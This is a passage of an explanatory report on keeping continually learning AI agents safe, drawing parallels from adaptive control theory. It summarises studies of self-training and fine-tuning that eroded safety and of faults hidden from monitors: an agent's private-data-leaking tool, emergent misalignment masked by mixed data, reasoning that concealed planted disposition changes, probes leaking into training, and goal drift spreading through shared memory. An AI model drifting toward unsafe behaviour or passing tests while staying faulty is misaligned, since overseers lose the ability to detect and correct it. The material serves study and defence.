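Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on coding problems they generated themselves, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on generated planning tasks. All of them became less safe on standard tests. Self-generated data can cause this without containing anything explicitly harmful. The researchers then repeated the self-training for 200 steps with two 7-billion-parameter models, testing them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, unlike the customer service agent's sudden collapse. Extra safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss.

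They also tested a computer-use agent that had trained on tasks built around its own recent failures. After this training, the agent followed harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

These experiments are limited evidence about deployed products. The training tasks came from AI systems instead of users, and some of the models were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Still, Das and colleagues cite earlier studies in which harmless fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) weakened a model's safety training or made the model careless with private information.

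Training on harmless data can do almost no damage to a model's safety. The update that made Bakman and colleagues' fragile Llama model unsafe left the ordinary version almost exactly as safe as before. That update was very small, so the result is consistent with a gradual decline over hundreds of steps. Developers therefore cannot predict the loss of safety just from knowing that the data were harmless, and have to test the updated model.

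### How much of this was hidden

Whether these faults are hidden depends on what the overseer measures. Both Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found the loss of safety with ordinary benchmarks, so repeating those tests would have revealed it. An overseer who tracked only how many tasks the agents completed could easily have missed it. In Das and colleagues' selected tests, that number rose while the safety failures appeared.

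Han and colleagues measured a case in which performance on the usual tasks gave almost no warning of a fault. Their agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. An agent that can solve an easy problem either way nets 1.0 by reasoning alone and 0.5 with the tool. On a hard problem, the tool is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

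The agents worked on easy problems and kept a record of their past choices and rewards. The researchers tested them on hard problems after each round. The table shows the results after five rounds.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to use the tool | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

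Accuracy on easy problems hardly changed. An overseer who saw only the agents' daily work would have noticed them using the tool less, which looks efficient. This is the same problem as drift in a behaviour that is rarely used in deployment, except that here the stored record changed rather than the weights.

Faults in an agent's tools may be harder to find than faults in its instructions or memory. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the written reasoning of agents based on one model, Kimi K2.5. It caught about 90 percent of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their instructions or memory, but only 54.8 percent from agents that had changed their tools. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request instead of by default. An agent can use such a tool without any sign of risk in its reasoning, because the fault is in the tool's code.

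Most of this evidence therefore shows agents becoming less safe in ways that a safety test revealed. None of these studies shows an agent adapting in a way that let it pass a safety test while it remained unsafe, which would be the closest equivalent to a controller cancelling the effect of a fault. Composer's invalid commands and the cheating in Vaid's experiments come nearest, because both removed the evidence of failure from the signal used to judge the behaviour. Neither was hard to recognise for someone who examined the behaviour itself.

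### Could an agent's values change after release?

Some researchers worry that an agent that keeps learning could acquire new goals as well as bad habits. The 2026 forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways this might happen. Before release, developers can choose what a model learns from, but an agent that learns on the job is trained by whatever the job rewards. The post compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

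An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. For instance, if being helpful conflicts with being harmless, it might decide that one matters more and save that conclusion. If many copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's conclusion could spread to the rest. The post cites an argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because they give an agent a reason to shape future copies.

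Continual learning would also make pre-release tests less informative, because testers would struggle to recreate months of accumulated memories. According to the post, all of these risks are much more severe if people cannot read the updates and the updates can take a model arbitrarily far from the tested version. The post says AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the general public, but that competition from open-source developers could push them to.

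So far this is an argument about future systems, and the experiments above do not test it directly because they measure behaviour, not goals. The agents in Shao and colleagues' 40 cases behaved unsafely only when they had the misleading memory, so the memory can explain their behaviour without any change in their goals. Vaid found that written notes passed on little of the cheating, which is weak evidence against easy spread through text, though those notes came from a single task rather than months of work.

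One reader objected in the comments that the post omitted wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. One of the post's writers agreed that it deserved a mention but considered it less central, because a model could also do this during ordinary training and an agent that learns in use does not necessarily have access to its reward. The writer accepted that continual learning makes such access more likely.

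The post also describes benefits. Memories stored in ordinary language would give overseers something to inspect besides the agent's reasoning and actions. Developers could also correct an agent soon after it misbehaved. The same commenter suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is probably a better guide to its values than its outputs, because those choices are harder to fake.

A reviewer who can read a memory may still miss the problem in it. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe step in each harmful skill would look to a reviewer. For three of the skill-writing methods, the average was between 3.8 and 4.2 with every agent they tested. The skills were plain text files that anyone could open, but many of the unsafe steps looked like ordinary parts of the job.

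## Limiting what adaptation can change

Reviewers can miss a harmful update, so engineers also limit how much any update can change a system. Adaptive control has several standard methods for this, and machine learning has exact or loose equivalents for most of them.

### Update rules that resist drift

The estimator that mistook a disturbance for a change in the plant can serve as a test case. It predicts the plant's output as its estimate θ times the input *w*, and an unrestrained rule moves θ in proportion to the prediction error *e*:

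$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \gamma\, w\, e$$

In that example, an input of 0.01 and a disturbance of 0.04 moved the estimate from the true value of 1 to 5.

A dead zone stops the update while the error is small:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \begin{cases} \gamma\, w\, e & \text{if } |e| > d_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *d*<sub>0</sub> is 0.05, the disturbance never triggers an update, and the estimate stays at 1. To choose *d*<sub>0</sub>, the designer has to know how large disturbances can get. The estimator also becomes less accurate, because it stops correcting real errors once they shrink to 0.05.

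Leakage adds a steady pull toward a prior value θ<sub>0</sub>:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \gamma\left[w\, e - \sigma(\theta - \theta_0)\right]$$

With σ at 0.001 and a prior value of 1, the estimate settles at 1.36 instead of 5. A common version pulls the estimate toward zero, which can make an estimator lose what it has learned. With this version and no disturbance, the estimate in this example would slide from the correct value of 1 to 0.09, because the input is too weak to hold it in place. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) also describes a variant that multiplies the pull by the size of the error, so the pull disappears when the predictions are right.

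Projection keeps the estimate within fixed limits. In its simplest form, the program applies this after every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \min(\max(\theta, \theta_{\min}), \theta_{\max})$$

With limits of 0.5 and 2, the drift stops at 2. The limits must include the true value and exclude dangerous values. In Tsakalis's simulation of a drifting controller, projection held the learned multiple between −4 and 4, but the output still burst because the loop was unstable well inside those limits.

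The last restraint suspends adaptation when the recent input carries too little information:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \begin{cases} \gamma\, w\, e & \text{if } \int_{t-T}^{t} w^2\, d\tau \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a window of 100 seconds and a threshold α of 1, the square of a constant input of 0.01 adds up to only 0.01, so adaptation is suspended and the estimate stays at 1. The estimate can go out of date during the suspension. With several parameters, the test has to cover every combination of them, as the persistent excitation condition does.

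Now suppose there was no disturbance and the plant's parameter really did change from 1 to 5. The output is 0.05 in both cases, so each rule gives the same estimate as it did with the disturbance. The table shows the size of the error when the input returns to 1 and any disturbance stops.

| Restraint | Estimate after the quiet period | Error if it was a disturbance | Error if the plant changed |
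|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Dead zone | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Leakage toward 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 3.64 |
| Projection | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Suspension | 1 | 0 | 4 |

No rule can do well in both columns, because the data are the same in both. Choosing a restraint means assuming that the plant has not changed, which is usually true but is false when there is a fault.

The restraints also differ in how long they leave an overseer's alarm on. If the plant changed, an alarm set at an error of 0.1 sounds as soon as the input returns. With a dead zone, leakage or suspension, the estimator learns the new value and the alarm stops within about five seconds. With projection, the estimate is stuck at 2, the error stays at 3, and the alarm stays on, like a car's warning light once the fuel correction has reached its limit.

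#### What the guarantees cover

If the plant is constant and the dead zone is wider than the largest disturbance, the error eventually stays within the dead zone. Tsakalis proves that this guarantee disappears when the true parameters can move. However slowly they move, some combination of input and movement makes the error keep returning to at least:

$$W D - d_0\sqrt{n}$$

*W* is the largest input, *D* is the width of the range the parameters may occupy, and *n* is the number of parameters. For one parameter between 1 and 5, an input of up to 1 and a dead zone of 0.05, the formula gives 3.95. It does not include the speed of the movement, so a slower fault builds up the same error over a longer time.

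In Tsakalis's simulation, the dead zone greatly reduced the bursts but let the tracking error reach nearly 2 in the busy phases, even with a constant plant. A different design did better by using a second estimator to narrow the projection limits, ruling out parameter values inconsistent with the measurements. After the first burst, the limits excluded most of the destabilising values. Later bursts were small, and the error in the busy phases went to zero.

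Limits that can only narrow are risky if the plant can change, because a fault may move the true value outside them. No value within the limits then fits the measurements, and the estimator has to restart. Tsakalis treats this as a practical difficulty, but the mismatch would also be a useful alarm.

Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, compare what the restraints require. Projection needs a known bound on the parameters, and leakage does not. A dead zone by itself protects only against limited disturbances and starting errors. Their own design combines a dead zone with a single adjustable gain that depends on *z*:

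$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Gamma e^{-z}\max(0,\; V - \varepsilon)$$

*V* measures how far the plant is from its target, and ε is the distance the designer will tolerate. *V* provably ends up within ε and stays there, and *z* stays finite, even if the unknown parameters keep changing and nobody knows their bounds. The proof requires that the command could, in principle, cancel every disturbance, and that the designer knows which direction each command pushes the plant.

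This design never estimates the plant, so it avoids the problem of bad estimates. Because *z* can only rise, its value is a permanent record that something pushed the plant out of bounds, but the record cannot show whether the cause was a fault or a passing disturbance.

### Changing a controller in safe steps

A controller can also limit how much it changes its behaviour in one step. Anderson's 2005 paper recommends "safe" changes, which are steps small enough to be justified by current knowledge of the system being controlled. It also recommends a warning when the controller cannot meet its objective.

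The plant whose model fitted only one controller shows how this works. At a gain *k* of 0.8, each disturbance shrinks to 0.5 of its size per step, and the engineer wants to lower the gain to 0.2. Suppose all they know about *b*, the strength of the command's effect, is that it is positive and at most 1.5. At any lower gain, the factor is then at most:

$$0.5 + 1.5\,(0.8 - k)$$

This stays below 1, the limit of stability, as long as the gain *k* is above 0.47, so the engineer can safely lower it to 0.5. At 0.5 they measure a factor of 0.8, which reveals the plant's true parameters and shows that a gain of 0.2 would be unstable.

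At this point the controller should report that it cannot meet the objective. This report is useful to an overseer because the plant's good behaviour at the old gain did not reveal the problem. A controller that switched to the lowest safe gain without reporting the problem would avoid the same accident but leave the overseer uninformed.

### Equivalents in machine learning

Some of these restraints have exact equivalents in machine learning. L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and Gaudio and colleagues show that its update rule is leakage toward zero. If the penalty instead applies to the distance from the original weights θ<sub>0</sub>, gradient descent on a loss *L* becomes leakage toward a prior value:

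$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \sigma(\theta - \theta_0)\right]$$

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own σ, which is larger for weights that mattered more to an earlier task. Projection in control corresponds to projected gradient descent, which moves the weights back to the nearest allowed point after each step. Although the formulas are shared, the stability guarantees from control do not necessarily carry over, because most of the proofs assume a model that is linear in its parameters.

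Gaudio and colleagues also compare the dead zone with early stopping, but the comparison is only approximate. Early stopping ends training when the error on separate validation data starts to rise, while a dead zone lets adaptation resume whenever the error grows.

Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into new training. It resembles persistent excitation because it keeps testing behaviours that are missing from the new data, but it covers only the behaviours somebody chose to store. The two-weight model from the discussion of rare requests shows why replay can work better than a penalty. Both weights start at 1, and the model has to raise its answer to common requests from 2 to 3 while still answering 1 to rare ones. Pulling both weights equally toward 1, with σ at 0.5, gives 2.8 for common requests and 1.4 for rare ones, so both answers are wrong. Replaying rare requests gives weights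 of 2 and 1, which produce the right answers. EWC would also work here by protecting only the second weight, but it has to estimate which weights matter, and in a large network they matter in combination.

Developers can also confine updates to a few parameters, as Tent does. LoRA trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. Both methods limit the directions in which a model can move, but not how far it can move, and Tent still collapsed on long streams.

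A reset is like leakage applied all at once. RDumb's regular resets prevented collapse but discarded useful learning along with the errors. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) identifies poor timing and this loss of knowledge as the main weaknesses of existing resets. It proposes adaptive, selective resets and a way to recover important knowledge afterwards.

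### Preserving safety during further training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether such restraints can preserve a language model's safety training. They first trained each model on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained it on mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code, as a company might with a customer's data. The replay methods could reuse stored safety examples equal to 5 percent of the new data. The table shows results for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) when the new data were harmless. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

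| Method | Restraint | Harmful answers after maths | Maths score | Harmful answers after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None beyond LoRA | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | Pull toward original weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | Pull toward original internal responses | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | Blocks steps that worsen stored examples | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
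| DER | Replay with the original outputs | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh | Replay with partial unlearning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| MagMax | Merges old and new weights | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Every method, including ordinary training, used LoRA, which limits updates to small low-rank matrices, so this limit did not protect safety by itself. Keeping the weights close to their original values is also a poor way to preserve the model's original behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, prevented more than half the learning on code, and on mathematics it left the model unsafe.

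The researchers then replaced 10 percent of the new data with harmful requests and compliant answers. After mathematics training, A-GEM's rate of harmful answers rose to 16.6 percent, but DER's rose only to 2.3 percent. With 30 percent harmful data, DER's rate was 4.8 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for ordinary training. LwF's rate rose from 2.7 percent with 10 percent harmful data to 55.6 percent with 20 percent. LwF's results for clean data and for 10 percent harmful data are identical to the decimal on both mathematics and sentiment, including the task scores, so its apparent robustness at 10 percent needs checking.

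DER also did best overall on Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). But its added safety came with more refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. After mathematics training in which a tenth of the data was harmful, the Llama model refused 14.4 percent of these requests with DER, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary training.

#### Choosing which examples to learn from

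Replay requires a stock of safety examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve safety without one by leaving out the training examples that would change the model most. They measured the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly that example would move the weights. In every batch, they removed examples with unusually high or low losses, then kept the fifth of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median size.

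The researchers trained three models on four datasets in turn, covering general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the stages of training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
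| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Selected fifth | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Some of the improvement came from using less data, but selecting examples did much better than choosing them at random. Compared with ordinary training, average task scores were about the same on Llama and higher on the two Qwen models. Limiting the size of each step without removing any examples lowered Qwen2.5's figure only to 31.2 percent, so the content of the examples mattered more than the size of the steps. EWC was again unreliable, and on a second set of attacks Llama did slightly worse with it than without it.

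The order of the datasets made a large difference, and a deployed system cannot control the order in which new conditions arise. On Llama, selection gave 18.3 percent in the original order but 1.0 and 0.8 percent in two others.

Sample selection is almost the reverse of a dead zone, which ignores small errors and learns from large ones. The examples with the largest gradients tend to be those that disagree most with the model. In an audit of one dataset, these were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clashed with the model's wordy style, so leaving them out did little harm. In deployment, they could also be the first evidence that conditions have changed, and filtering them out would delay the model's response to the change.

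Neither study resembles a long deployment. Alssum and colleagues trained each model on one new task, and Bach and colleagues on four, with a single pass through each. At its fastest release schedule, Cursor would make four updates in a day. Both studies also measured safety mainly by whether models complied with harmful requests, although Bach and colleagues tested truthfulness and common sense too. A model that had learned to flatter users, or to issue invalid commands as Composer did, could pass all of these tests.

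### When a restraint hides the remaining fault

Any pull toward old values relies on those values having been good. Suppose the estimator's plant really has changed from 1 to 5, and σ equals *w*², which makes the pull as strong as the data. The estimate then settles at 3, and it takes more than twice as long to reach 2.9 as it would without the pull. Half the error remains, but this keeps the change visible. A weaker pull lets the estimate correct faster and more completely, but leaves less error for a monitor to detect.

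The same conflict arises when a developer wants to fix a model's original behaviour. If a model refuses legitimate medical questions, replaying its old refusals works against the correction, and resetting the model to its original weights brings the fault back.

A restraint can also reduce a fault's effects just enough for it to pass the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to give dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix harmless examples in with the bad ones, which resembles replay.

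Mixing other data with the insecure code seemed to prevent misaligned answers to standard questions, but not to prompts that resembled the training data. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, models trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code had a similar result. Those models did well on standard tests but gave misaligned answers to prompts that contained coding cues.

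A second experiment used recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness matched the original model's.

The researchers deliberately added the bad examples and trained each model in one or two rounds, so these results do not show how often a deployed model would develop such a fault. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present, and they consider the remedies potentially useful for that reason. But an overseer who relied on the standard questions would have recorded the fault as cured.

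The low rates of harmful answers in Alssum and colleagues' tests are somewhat better evidence of safety. Both the bad examples in the training data and the test questions were harmful requests, so the tests contained the most obvious cue. The tests would be less informative about kinds of bad examples that nobody knew were in the data.

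## Keeping faults detectable with fixed references, test inputs and records

Limits on adaptation reduce the damage it can do, but an overseer still needs evidence of what it has done. That evidence has to come from something adaptation can't alter, such as an unchanged copy of the system, a deliberate test input, a record of each update, or a measurement that isn't used in training.

### An unchanged model beside the adapting one

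The simplest frozen reference is a copy of the original model that receives the same inputs as the adapting model, but whose answers no one acts on. The overseer also keeps a fixed set of labelled test questions and periodically tests the adapting model on them.

In the earlier example of nightly retraining, running the original model alongside the retrained one would have revealed that conditions had changed. The table shows how an overseer might interpret different combinations of error rates if both models started at 10 percent.

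| Original model, current inputs | Adapting model, current inputs | Adapting model, old test set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 10% | Conditions changed and adaptation made up for most of it |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | Conditions changed and adaptation did not help |
| 10% | 15% | 15% | Adaptation damaged the model |
| 20% | 11% | 18% | Conditions changed, and the model lost some of its old ability while adapting |

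Running the copy on every input roughly doubles the computing cost, though a random sample of inputs may be enough. The first two columns also require correct answers for current inputs, which may arrive late or never. Without them, the overseer can still count how often the two models disagree. If each question has only one right answer, two models that disagree can't both be right, so their error rates and the share of disagreements *d* satisfy:

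$$e_{\text{original}} + e_{\text{adapting}} \ge d$$

If the two models disagree on 16 percent of inputs, at least one of them is wrong on at least 8 percent, but the count doesn't show which. Agreement is weak evidence that the system has no faults, because a fault that was present before release, or a broken sensor that feeds both models, causes both to make the same mistakes.

When some correct answers arrive, the overseer will want to check the model against them continually, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a test that avoids this buildup of false alarms. It computes an upper bound on the model's original error rate from a fixed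 labelled sample, and a lower bound on its average error rate since deployment. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if the upper bound is 12 percent and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the lower bound must exceed 17 percent.

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset limit, even if conditions keep changing. The test ignores harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed the test for a fixed model. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, described earlier, makes a similar comparison for models that adapt, and it doesn't need labels.

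#### Monitoring disagreement without labels

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement differently in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their monitor, D3M, compares a model's answers with those of slightly different versions of the same model. The versions tend to disagree more on inputs the model gets wrong.

The model's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. Before deployment, the monitor draws many batches of normal inputs. For each batch, it samples many alternative sets of answers from those ranges and records the largest share of answers in any one set that differ from the model's own. After deployment, it repeats the calculation on new batches and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90 percent of the normal batches, so about one normal batch in ten causes a false alarm.

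With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected 69 percent of harmful shifts in heart disease data, 74 percent in a set of photographs and 99 percent in tissue images. With batches of 10, the rates fell to 38, 40 and 89 percent. The results on the heart disease data varied widely between repeated runs. On hospital records, D3M raised few alarms over several years in which the model's performance hardly changed, but it did raise alarms when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was used on patients from other age groups.

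The monitored model was fixed in all these experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues treat adaptation as one possible response to an alarm. Their results may not apply to a model that adapts by becoming more confident. More extreme scores would probably make the sampled versions agree more often, so the alarm could stop while the errors remained. Monitoring a frozen copy would avoid this, but it would measure how hard the inputs are for the original model, not how often the adapted model is wrong.

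#### Recreating a change on old data

An alarm also doesn't show what caused a change or how much harm it does. Suppose a music streaming service uses a model to predict which customers will cancel, and recorded listening drops. Customers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a failed database operation may have filled the listening records with zeros, making the model's predictions wrong even though the customers haven't changed.

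*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a change in the data harms a model's predictions by recreating the change in old data with known outcomes. If 60 percent of customers' ages are missing, the test deletes ages from the old records at the same rate. If the mix of customers has changed, the test gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones. It then runs the model on the altered records and checks the predictions against the known outcomes.

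Recreating the wrong kind of change makes the estimate of a model's performance worse. In one illustration, an estimate made by reweighting customers was within 0.01 of the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) when customers' behaviour had changed. When a database operation had failed instead, the estimate was off by 0.16, a larger error than assuming no change would have given.

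Recreating both kinds of change usually worked best. For the streaming service, with missing data and a changing mix of customers, the estimated F1 score was off by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.10 for ordinary reweighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. But for a model that predicts loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate.

Leest and colleagues also followed the streaming model over 12 simulated weeks of deployment, with labels arriving 37 days late. In week 6, many failed database operations did little harm, while a changed payment code did more. But the method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons the method could not recreate.

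These models were fixed too, and Leest and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend directly to continually retrained models. A developer could repeat the test after every update, but would have to keep the old labelled records out of retraining, because a model trained on those records would do better on them than on new customers.

### Test inputs that reveal a hidden fault

Sometimes no amount of passive monitoring can distinguish a fault from harmless conditions. In the earlier worked example, a plant at 60 percent effectiveness and a healthy plant working against a steady load needed the same command of 1.67. A probe, an input supplied to reveal a system's condition, can tell them apart. Adding *v* to the command changes the healthy plant's output by *v* and the faulty plant's output by 0.6*v*, whatever the load.

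Suppose each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The overseer freezes the controller's own command, then alternately adds and subtracts *v* for 100 measurements. Averaging the response in the direction of each push cancels the load and reduces the noise to 0.02. If the alarm threshold allows a false alarm in one test out of 100, the probability of detecting the fault is:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\,v}{0.02} - 2.33\right)$$

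Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*. A larger probe is more likely to find the fault but disturbs the output more. To compare the two effects, suppose the chance of a fault is 2 percent, catching one saves $1,000, a false alarm costs $50, and the disturbance costs $125 times *v*<sup>2</sup>.

| Probe size *v* | Chance of detecting the fault | Increase in mean squared output error during the test | Expected net saving |
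|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 6% | $1.0 |
| 0.10 | 37% | 25% | $5.7 |
| 0.15 | 75% | 56% | $11.7 |
| 0.20 | 95% | 100% | $13.6 |
| 0.30 | over 99.9% | 225% | $8.3 |

A probe of 0.2 is the best of these. Halving its size and testing for four times as long would give the same chance of detection and the same total squared disturbance.

Weighing information against disturbance in this way is a simple case of dual control, in which an action both serves the task and gains information. The engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea in 1960. A controller that minimized only the immediate error would never probe, because a probe always increases that error. A full dual controller would also calculate how each possible observation could improve its later commands, but the number of possibilities grows so fast that engineers usually have to approximate this calculation.

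Dual control can fail if the controller's estimate of the chance of a fault is too low. If the estimate were 0.02 percent instead of 2 percent, a probe of 0.2 would save an expected 19 cents but cause a disturbance costing $5. The controller would therefore stop probing and never collect the evidence that could correct its estimate.

Active fault diagnosis focuses on the detection half of the problem. The engineer adds a signal designed to separate healthy from faulty behaviour. If the noise has a known limit, the right signal can make the diagnosis certain. For example, if the error in the average response never exceeds 0.05, the healthy and faulty responses can't overlap once 0.4*v* exceeds 0.1, so any probe larger than 0.25 will tell them apart.

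However, the probe needs room below the command limit. With a limit of 2, the faulty plant has 0.33 left, which is enough for this test. A plant that has lost half its effectiveness already needs the full command, so the overseer can't raise the command further. Probing is therefore best done early, before compensation uses up the margin.

### Probes for language models

For a language model, a probe is a prompt for which the overseer knows what counts as acceptable behaviour. For example, an overseer could send a customer service agent an unreasonable refund request and check that it refuses. A single answer proves little because models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the overseer first has to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

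*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured this variation for several sets of probes. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. One set used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or powers that its task does not require. Other sets tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. A separate AI model classified the answers.

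The null test compared two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. From the remaining variation, Kaplan calculated the smallest change that the probes would detect 80 percent of the time. This was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. With 35 questions about harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

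The AI classifier's labels matched the reviewers' on 96 percent of replies with a clear position, but it mistakenly assigned categories to replies based on a misreading of the question. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variation, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve the measurement more than improving the classifier.

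#### Planted changes that reasoning concealed

To check that the probes could detect a real change, Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The table compares Qwen at each share with the same model trained only on correct advice, and shows how much less often it gave acceptable answers about self-interest. The last column shows how far a reading of internal activity associated with power-seeking shifted, as a percentage of the shift in the model trained entirely on harmful advice.

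| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The model trained on 75 percent harmful advice looked almost the same as the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but differed from it by 30 points when reasoning was off. In a separate run with that model, 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change, reducing it from 20.9 points to 4.7.

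This resembles a controller compensating for a weak actuator, although the model was not adapting during the tests. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reaching bad conclusions in its reasoning and then concealing them. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Whatever the cause, an operator who shortened or switched off the reasoning to save money could expose a fault that the usual tests had missed.

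A single overall score can hide a change too. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the average across all seven showed no clear change.

Kaplan tested two small models with planted changes. The experiments did not include a provider's ordinary updates or a model that learns during use.

#### How repeated use spoils a probe

A model that keeps learning can learn from the probes. If its answers enter its memory or training data along with a rating or correction, it may improve on the probes without improving elsewhere. Suppose a model mishandles 20 percent of a certain kind of request, but half the probes have leaked into its training and it now passes all the leaked ones. The measured failure rate would be 10 percent.

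The overseer can test a temporary copy of the model with learning switched off, then delete the copy. The overseer can also keep some questions unused for later tests. If the model does much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked. This takes more work, because someone has to write and check the new questions. Kaplan reviewed every question before using it.

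A model might also recognise a probe and behave differently. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's probes were to come from a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. The most test-like self-interest questions showed no more or less change than the others, which suggests that recognition did not distort these results. But Kaplan did not study a model that was deliberately hiding a change. Probes that resemble real requests would be harder to recognise, but their right answers may also be harder to determine.

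### Records of every update

Each update gives evidence of what the system is adapting to, which may be a fault. In the observer that learned a correction term, the term still showed the fault after the residual had faded. A developer can keep similar evidence by recording the size, direction and cause of every update and saving each version of the system.

A log of update sizes also needs to record the total distance from the original weights, because updates of the same size can add up to very different changes. Suppose a model makes 100 updates, each moving its weights a distance of 0.01. The weights typically end up about 0.1 from where they started if the directions are random and unrelated, but 1.0 away if every update points the same way. The logged sizes would be identical in both cases, and no single entry would look unusual.

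A developer can't interpret a direction in billions of weights unaided, but can record movement along a few directions associated with known traits. Kaplan's internal readings tracked such directions and rose with the share of harmful advice in the training data, even when the model's answers looked normal. But training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content did, without making the model behave worse. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could also shift some readings by about 20 percent of their full range. A large movement therefore shows only that the model has changed. To judge whether the change was harmful, Kaplan compared each reading with that of a model trained on the same amount of harmless data.

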